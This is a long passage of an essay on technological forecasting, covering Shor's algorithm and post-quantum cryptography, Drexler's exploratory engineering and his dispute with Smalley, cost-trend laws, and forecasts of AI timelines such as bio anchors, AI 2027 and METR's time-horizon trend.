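In 1994, Peter Shor of AT&T proved that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, you can divide the successive powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by checking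 each power. A quantum computer can hold all the powers at once in a combination called a superposition. Shor showed how to make the unwanted possibilities cancel, as overlapping waves do, so that a measurement reveals the length of the pattern. The number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits.

In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, the full version of his 1994 paper, Shor wrote that nobody knew how to build a quantum computer. He could still prove what one would do, because different mathematical models of the machine appeared able to solve the same problems efficiently. It made no difference whether the parts were atoms or particles of light. He allowed that small quantum computers might be possible while large ones met fundamental difficulties, because contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions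 and small inaccuracies build up over a long calculation. By the late 1990s, Shor and others had proved that a quantum computer can correct its own errors during a calculation, provided that each operation is reliable enough.

Estimates of the machine's size have changed far more than the basic result. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take eight hours and 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced this to less than a million qubits and less than a week, under the same hardware assumptions. All of the improvement came from better methods. For example, researchers had widely assumed that factoring an *n*-bit number needed at least *n* error-corrected qubits, until three cryptographers showed in 2024 that fewer were enough. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with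 a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) presents a design for a machine with half a million qubits, split into linked modules.

Real machines remain tiny by comparison. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) gave 15 as the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating. But error correction is improving quickly. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that in memory tests, the 98-qubit Helios machine had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for an earlier Google chip.

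The move to quantum-resistant encryption may be the clearest case of people preparing for a technology on the basis of a proof, before the technology exists. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can decrypt them, so anything that must stay secret for decades is already at risk. NIST, the American standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016 and issued the first three standards in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. By October 2025, most of the traffic from human users that Cloudflare handles used encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

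### The lattice results of 2026

Shor proved that a quantum computer could break RSA, but he didn't prove that the new standards would be safe from one. Two of the three, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems to be very hard, even for a quantum computer, but nobody has proved this. Cryptographers believe it because their attacks have failed. To keep the keys small, both standards use structured lattices, whose points follow an algebraic pattern that an attacker might be able to exploit.

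On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased version of its model Claude had found. The main one gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For example, an attack that takes 2^*n* steps needs 2²⁵⁶ steps when *n* is 256 and 2¹⁰²⁴ when *n* is 1,024. An attack that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps needs only 2⁶⁴ and 2¹⁰⁰. These figures leave out the constants in the real formula, which are enormous.

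The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, studied the papers before their release. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards, making it much less efficient than known attacks. The speed-up appears as *n*, the size of each structured block, increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to the new systems while standardising more alternatives that rely on different mathematics.

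Anthropic also found evidence in favour of lattices without the special structure. In a statement reproduced by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, it said that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but posed no practical threat. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. The urgency was partly due to a separate set of discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the American government of unpublished findings that affect some encryption now in use, though officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

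Shor's 1994 theorem is still true, but it described only one of the things quantum computers can do to encryption, and nobody knew how many others there were. Someone designing a replacement needs to know all of them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an earlier warning, in which its researchers used another Claude model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST reduced the danger by basing its third standard, SLH-DSA, on different mathematics, which the lattice attack does not affect.

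### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler turned this kind of reasoning into a method he called exploratory engineering, which uses known physical law to work out what a device could do before anyone can build it. He described the method most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about machines made of precisely arranged atoms, and later cited Tsiolkovsky as a forerunner.

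Drexler's main rule is to leave wide safety margins. An exploratory engineer can't build a prototype and correct it, so the design has to work even if many of the estimates are wrong. If friction might be anywhere between one and ten units, the designer assumes ten or more. The designer also prefers parts that are easy to analyse to parts that would perform best. For this reason, Drexler designed a computer that calculates by sliding tiny rods, although he expected electronic computers to be faster. He calculated that a million of its rod-operated switches would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide and run at a billion cycles per second on about 60 billionths of a watt. He meant the design to show that computers at least this small and efficient are possible, not to predict that anyone would build it.

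Margins matter more as a design becomes more complicated. If a machine has ten essential parts and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole machine has only a 35 percent chance. If the designer has three independent options for every part, each 90 percent likely to work, the machine's chance rises to 99 percent. But if the options all rely on the same mistaken theory, they are not independent, and the extra ones add very little.

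The most controversial machine Drexler proposed was the molecular assembler, which would build products by bringing reactive molecules together in programmed positions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined assemblers that copied themselves, and warned that they might spread out of control. Heat makes everything shake at this scale, which might spoil an assembler's aim. The typical displacement of an arm's tip is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *s* the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A stiff enough arm could therefore aim at a single atom.

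### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers could never work, for two reasons. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that an assembler's fingers would not all fit where they were needed. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms in a very small space, and the assembler would need a finger, itself made of atoms, to control each one. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off in the right place.

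Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His arm would hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, and the atoms would then rearrange as they do in any reaction. He pointed to the ribosome, a part of living cells that has no such fingers but still builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies.

Chemical & Engineering News published their final exchange in December 2003. Smalley discussed the ribosome and asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind. He argued that if assemblers used something like enzymes, they would have to work in water and could never make steel or a silicon chip. If they used something else, he argued, Drexler needed to explain the reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the way you want. Drexler replied that holding molecules in position prevents most unwanted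 reactions, because the wrong molecules never meet. He compared the ribosome to a bird, which shows that flight is possible but does not set the limits of aircraft.

Smalley's objection about fingers was weak, because it applied to a machine that Drexler had not designed. His question about the reactions was much better. Drexler's calculations were strongest on stiffness, vibration and heat, where the physics is simple and the margins can be wide. But whether a particular molecule will bond where it should depends on its exact structure, and a small error in the calculated energy can change the predicted result. In 2006, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such systems, and recommended experiments.

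Research has supported parts of both positions. In 1999, before the dispute began, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a chosen iron atom. In 2008, researchers in Japan swapped single atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature, writing the symbol for silicon in silicon atoms. That same year, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published computer calculations for a set of nine molecular tools that could build diamond, the kind of detail that Smalley, who died in 2005, had asked for. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order, but each molecule joins only a few and takes hours. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and experiments have neither confirmed nor refuted Drexler's claim.

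Drexler's forecast about the route was more successful. In 1981, he proposed that chemists begin by designing new proteins, which they could not yet do. David Baker's group made a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this kind of work.

### When the method works

A calculation of this kind needs a settled theory, tested under conditions like those in which the machine will operate. Tsiolkovsky had Newton's mechanics. Szilard had no theory of which nuclei would release neutrons, so he could only describe what would follow if one did. Even a settled theory gives the wrong answer if the theorist leaves something out. In 1862, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, though he allowed for the possibility of an unknown source of energy. His physics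 of heat was sound, but the Sun does have such a source, nuclear fusion, and the real figure is about 4.6 billion years.

The result also must not depend on the details of the design. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that a single machine, given the right instructions, could carry out any calculation that any of his other machines could. He imagined it reading symbols from a paper tape, but the proof still held when engineers built computers with valves and later silicon chips. Campbell's figure of a million tons, by contrast, depended entirely on the flight he had chosen.

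Finally, a lower bound on performance is safer to calculate than a best guess, because it is wrong only if the machine turns out worse. Frisch and Peierls could have calculated the largest critical mass consistent with the measurements, which might have been hundreds of kilograms, and then asked whether a factory could separate that much uranium-235. Their memorandum would have been less exciting, but its conclusion would not have depended on a poorly known number.

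A lower bound on what a technology can do is of little use to someone who has to defend against it, because the technology may be able to do much more. Defenders need an upper bound, which has to cover every possible design, including the ones nobody has thought of. Carnot's limit on heat engines does this because it follows from a law that applies to all engines, but cryptographers have no such law for attacks on lattice-based cryptography.

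None of these calculations shows when a machine will be built. The gap between theory and machine was 54 years for the orbital rocket and five for the atomic bomb. The United States spent about two billion dollars on the bomb during the war. A machine can also be possible and never be built. From 1958, physicists and engineers in California designed Orion, a spacecraft that would be propelled by a series of small nuclear explosions. Their calculations suggested that it could carry far more than any chemical rocket. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended two years later.

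## The view that trends can be extended without knowing the invention

Tsiolkovsky could calculate what a rocket would do, but not when anyone would fly one. With extrapolation, a forecaster can estimate when a technology will reach a given cost or performance without knowing what kind of machine will reach it. The forecaster plots the measurements from past years and extends the trend into the future.

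Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extended a trend this way in 1965. The number of components on a chip had doubled roughly every year since 1959, to about 64, so he predicted 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades while the inventions behind it changed. In 2012 Intel began selling chips whose transistors stood up from the surface like fins. Since 2019, factories have printed the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which they make by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Moore made his 1965 forecast without being able to describe that light source.

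This approach seems to avoid Popper's argument, because the forecaster predicts a number without having to predict the discoveries behind it. But Popper's warning about mistaking a trend for a law still applies. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend held partly because the industry kept paying for more research, and anyone who extended it was assuming that this would continue.

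### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists apply the term "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The cost after *t* years is *p*ₜ = *p*₀e^(μ*t*), where *p*₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Computer chips are unusual only in how fast their cost falls. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports a μ of −0.50 for transistors, a fall of 39 percent a year, and −0.02 for American milk.

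Wright's law relates the cost of a product to the total number made rather than to time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number built. The general form is *c* = *ax*^(−*b*), where *c* is the cost per unit, *x* is the total produced so far, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so Wright's 20 percent corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

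The two laws suggest different policies. If cost depends on time, a government that wants cheap solar power can wait for it. If cost depends on experience, the government has to get people to buy panels while they are still expensive.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Differences between technologies mattered about ten times as much as differences between formulas.

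The near-tie has a simple explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out decades earlier. If total production grows exponentially at a rate *g* while cost falls exponentially at a rate *k*, cost also follows Wright's law, with *b* = *k*/*g*. Suppose a product gets 10 percent cheaper each year while total production grows by 30 percent (both as changes in the logarithm). Then *b* is one third, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 21 percent. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so they could hardly separate the two laws with their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports another close result, in which forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

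The Second World War provides a better test, because governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. Buying solar panels early therefore probably made them cheaper, though by less than Wright's law alone would imply.

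### How quickly the errors grow

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong the line is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*t = *y*t−1 + μ + *n*t

Each year the logarithm of the price changes by the drift μ plus a random shock *n*ₜ, whose standard deviation is *K*. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Someone who fits a fixed line through all the data would instead expect the price to return to the line.

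The forecast for τ years ahead is today's *y* plus τ times the estimated drift. If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes, and ℰ is the error in the logarithm of cost, the expected squared error is

E[(ℰ/*K*)²] = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data can remove it. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, which accumulates over the forecast but shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front accounts for estimating *K* from the same data. With five past changes, the last bracket equals 10 at a horizon of five years and 100 at twenty. With 33 past changes, it equals 32 at twenty years.

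Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, looking up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. The main reason seems to be that shocks cluster, so an unusually good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, fitted to these same errors.

Their forecast for solar panels starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. Over the 17 years to 2030, the logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7, which gives a price of 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The standard error is 0.15 × √(32/30 × (17 + 17²/33)), or 0.79, before the correction and 1.03 after it. One standard error is then a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8, so there are about two chances in three that the price will be between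 5 and 42 cents. The 95 percent range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18, and the chance of no improvement is about 5 percent. Chinese manufacturers were already selling panels for about 10 cents a watt in late 2024.

Farmer and Lafond's study is probably the best evidence that technological forecasting can work, but its sample was favourable. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known which ones to drop.

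Technologies that improve quickly are also harder to predict, and AI has far more in common with DNA sequencing, which improved quickly, than with milk. For DNA sequencing, the drift was −0.84 and *K* was 0.83, based on 12 yearly changes. Extending that trend for five years gives a 67-fold fall in cost. But even the uncorrected formula gives a standard error of 2.4, so an error of a factor of eleven in either direction would be ordinary.

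### From the brain to a date

Moore had a chip to count components on. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to extend trends to a technology that did not exist and for which nobody had a design. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when people would be able to afford enough training compute to produce AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It used the human brain as a guide to how much would be enough. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

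1. Estimate how much calculation the brain does. Cotra used a central figure of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.
2. Estimate how much calculation it would take to train a system with similar abilities. At the low end, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, it takes to become a skilled adult. At the high end, all the nervous systems in the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Four other estimates, most of them based on how much data artificial neural networks need, lie between these.
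3. Give each of the six estimates a weight. Cotra kept 10 percent for the possibility that all six were too low.
4. Reduce the requirement over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms. She assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
5. Forecast what the largest project could buy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, while spending would reach a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 percent of American GDP.
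6. For each year, calculate the probability that what the project could buy exceeds what it needs.

Cotra's median forecast was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's extension of her method originally gave 2040 for AGI but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than expected.

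The growth rates explain why the dates moved so far. Cotra's assumptions together imply that a project's effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Google DeepMind's researchers now estimate about tenfold a year. A project that needed a million times more effective compute would wait fifteen years at the first rate and six at the second. Cotra wrote in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that if the acceleration she sees in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

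Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, made the main objection in a 2021 essay on what he called "the trick that never works". He argued that how much computation the brain uses tells us almost nothing about how much an unknown machine would need, because engineers and evolution use resources in completely different ways. The method's history gives his argument some support. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing power to predict human-level AI by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040.

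Yudkowsky was right that the brain does little to narrow the range of possible requirements. Cotra's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so her median depends heavily on the weights, which she set by judgement. But because growth is exponential, an error of a factor of a thousand in the requirement would move the date by only about eight years at her growth rate and three at the current one. Moravec's successors also did better than he did. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s. That view was unusual then, but many researchers now hold something like it.

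### How long-range forecasters have done

Most forecasts list what an expert expects rather than extend a trend. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. The list included two-way pocket telephones and widespread business use of computers, but also artificial moons to light the ground at night, programmed dreams and months of human hibernation. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel of experts judge the list, and they considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The share was about 80 percent in computing and communications and below 50 percent in every other field.

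Albright attributed the gap to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing and communications. That supports extrapolation, although Kahn and Wiener may have known more about computers than about hibernation. "Very likely" should also mean a probability above 50 percent. If they had put each item at 90 percent and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they could have got by saying 50 percent every time.

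Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion. They had experts assess 1990s forecasts of the military technology of 2020 and found them quite accurate overall. Again, forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. The forecasters were looking twenty to thirty years ahead, about as far as Kahn and Wiener, but they were specialists writing about a single field in which new equipment takes decades to develop, and many of the systems of 2020 were already in laboratories at the time.

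Science-fiction writers and other futurists have also been graded, with mixed results. In 2022 the research consultancy Arb collected the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the unambiguous predictions, Asimov got about 44 percent right, Clarke 47 and Heinlein 37. Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists seemed fine. That year the programmer Dan Luu graded a group of well-known futurists and found that most of them were right no more than 10 percent of the time.

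Luu and Arb disagree partly because they graded different people, but their grading standards matter at least as much. Luu thought Arb was far too generous to vague or easy predictions. Kurzweil's record shows how much the standard can matter. He graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and considered 86 percent of them correct. Volunteers working with the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about 42 percent of a similar set correct. Luu, using his own selection of predictions and a strict standard, got 7 percent. Kurzweil's curves for the price of computation held up well, so most of his failures were in predicting what people would do with the computers.

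In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the studies available at the time and concluded that we can learn very little from them. The original forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many of their statements were too vague to grade. Nobody had measured how hard the questions were, so a list of forecasts that is 80 percent correct may contain mostly things that any informed person expected. This criticism applies to both the favourable and the unfavourable studies. The hindcasts on technology costs avoid most of these problems because they have numerical answers and a stated margin of error, but they cover only costs.

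### AI forecasts that have come due

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly political questions, and 80 experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war to estimate the probabilities of precisely defined events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

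The forecasters also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so the 2 percent forecast is harder to dismiss as bad luck. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 7 to 20 percent to the results that AI systems achieved, and the experts gave 21 to 44 percent. Both groups overestimated progress on some climate technologies, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

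Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the following period and found much the same ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd's own figures from March 2025, which he had presented as a continuation of existing trends, were also too low. A trend can be a poor guide even over eighteen months if it has just become steeper.

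*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which followers of Deutsch have criticised as prophecy, is the most detailed forecast of this period. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The forecasters combined extended trends with war games and their own judgement. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. These views are consistent because a distribution with a long tail of late dates has its median after its peak.

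Because the scenario contained many numbers, its authors could grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65 percent of the expected pace. In other words, what took 13 months in the scenario took 20 in reality. The results varied a great deal:

- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
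- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was supposed to rise from 72 percent to 85 by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104 percent of the pace in their model, but only 66 percent of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

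The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories, but counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They were grading their own predictions, though an outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was no harsher. It found that the predictions for the middle of 2025 had come true about a month late. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to 75 percent in July 2026.

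This is a good result for a scenario that many readers had dismissed as fiction. But the graded predictions were mostly about revenue, computing power and test scores, which had trends to extend. The most important part of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster, was set later and didn't follow from those trends.

### How far one year moved the date

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project regularly publish updated forecasts of when AI will reach several milestones, with their reasons. These updates are a useful measure of how much a careful forecast can change in a year. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A later one is a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company do without its human researchers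 as well.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with a new one, which put full automation of coding three to five years later. Better modelling accounted for more of this change than new evidence about AI did. In the old model, for example, the group had effectively assumed, without noticing, that improvements to AI software do not get harder to find. Correcting this and other overestimates of how much AI would speed up its own development accounted for about two of the five years. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now about 2030 and Lifland's about 2032.

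In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both relied heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. They also used a stricter version with an 80 percent success rate. They cut their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. He could not have derived that second change from the trend, because it was a judgement about how long a horizon would be enough.

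By August the group had found the time horizon unsatisfactory for this reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other trends, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

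The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had been 2031 in December 2025 and the end of 2028 in August.

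A single surprise can reasonably move a forecast that far. Suppose a forecaster puts 90 percent trust in a model that gives an event a 4 percent chance, and 10 percent in a rival that gives it 40 percent. If the event happens, trust in the rival rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.036), or about 53 percent. This case is weaker because the event was itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 using simpler extrapolations, and could not settle why its main model had been wrong.

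In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance to an automated coder by the middle of 2027. Eleven months later, he thought the harder milestone would probably arrive that year. The new date was within his earlier range, but near the edge. For planning, the range is probably more useful than the median, which moved years later in 2025 and years earlier in 2026.

### Which abilities come with the number

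Even a forecaster who predicts a number correctly may not know what the technology will make possible. Moore's curve gave the number of components on a chip in 1975, but it gave no indication of the spreadsheet or the video game. Similarly, AI developers use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and training compute. With these formulas, developers can estimate the error before they train a model, but not whether a model with that error will be able to find security flaws in software.

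The time horizon is meant to be closer to what people care about, but it too depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a horizon of three hours on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of one hour on the AI companies' tasks and sixty hours on the easily checked ones.

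*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates a much larger gap for real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own researchers' use of AI. The tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. Real tasks also tend to be less clearly defined than test questions, which have to be gradable.

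The effect on the forecast date depends on whether the gap is constant. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubles every four months, it will reach today's benchmark level in under two years, and a forecast based on the benchmark will be too early by that amount. More seriously, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would suggest. If that continues, the gap will widen every year, and no fixed correction will make the forecast accurate. Four months is too short a period to show whether the slower growth will last.

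### When the trend will end

A straight trend line does not show where the trend will stop. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft rose for more than thirty years but has not changed since 1976. Sometimes one trend stops while a closely related one continues. Until about 2005, making transistors smaller also made them faster, and processor clock speeds rose along with the number of components. Then chips began to overheat, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since, though the number of components kept growing. Programmers who had counted on faster processors had to learn to divide a program's work among several processors.

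Theory can sometimes show where a trend must stop. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated that a solar cell made from a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about a third of sunlight into electricity. A forecaster who only extended the rising trend in efficiency would eventually have predicted cells that exceed this limit. But forecasters could not have used the limit to predict the price of solar panels, which can keep falling long after efficiency stops rising.

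When forecasters don't know a trend's limit, they use rules of thumb. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If we observe a trend at a random point in its life, there is a 50 percent chance that we are in the first half and a 25 percent chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case it has less than a third of its present age left to run. METR's chart goes back about six years, so by this rule the trend has an even chance of continuing for another six and a one in four chance of ending within two. The rule uses no information about AI, so any real knowledge of what drives the trend should override it.

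Arithmetic can at least show that some trends have to end. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends this to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the size of today's world economy. One more year would take it to about $400 trillion. Either the trend breaks before then, or the world economy starts to grow at an unprecedented rate. We can't tell which from the revenue figures, and people can extend the trend in the same way while disagreeing about whether AGI is near.

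A trend may also become impossible to measure. To measure longer time horizons, METR has to write longer tasks and pay skilled people to complete them, and the cost rises with every doubling. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to stop measuring the trend by 2027, just when he most wanted to know whether the time horizon was still doubling at a steady rate or had started to double faster.

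## Does progress need a picture of the end state?

A forecaster can extend a trend without picturing the technology it leads to, but the engineers who keep the trend going may need to know what they are trying to build. One view is that great projects begin with an imagined result, and their leaders work backwards from it to find out what they must do first. Another view is that an ambitious goal misleads the people who pursue it, because the inventions needed to reach it look nothing like it.

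The answer affects how a forecaster should look for signs of a new technology. If inventors work back from an end state, anyone who knows their goal can make a fair guess at their next steps. But if great inventions grow out of work on something else, the forecaster may need to watch people other than those who announce the goal.

### Working backwards

The Moon landing is an example of working backwards. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon within the decade. The next year, NASA decided that a small craft would land and then rejoin a larger one in lunar orbit. Astronauts therefore had to dock two spacecraft, which nobody had done before, so crews practised it in Earth orbit in 1966. Engineers who only kept improving existing spacecraft would probably not have built a lander that could fly only near the Moon. Szilard also worked backwards when he imagined a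 chain reaction and then looked for an element that would sustain it.

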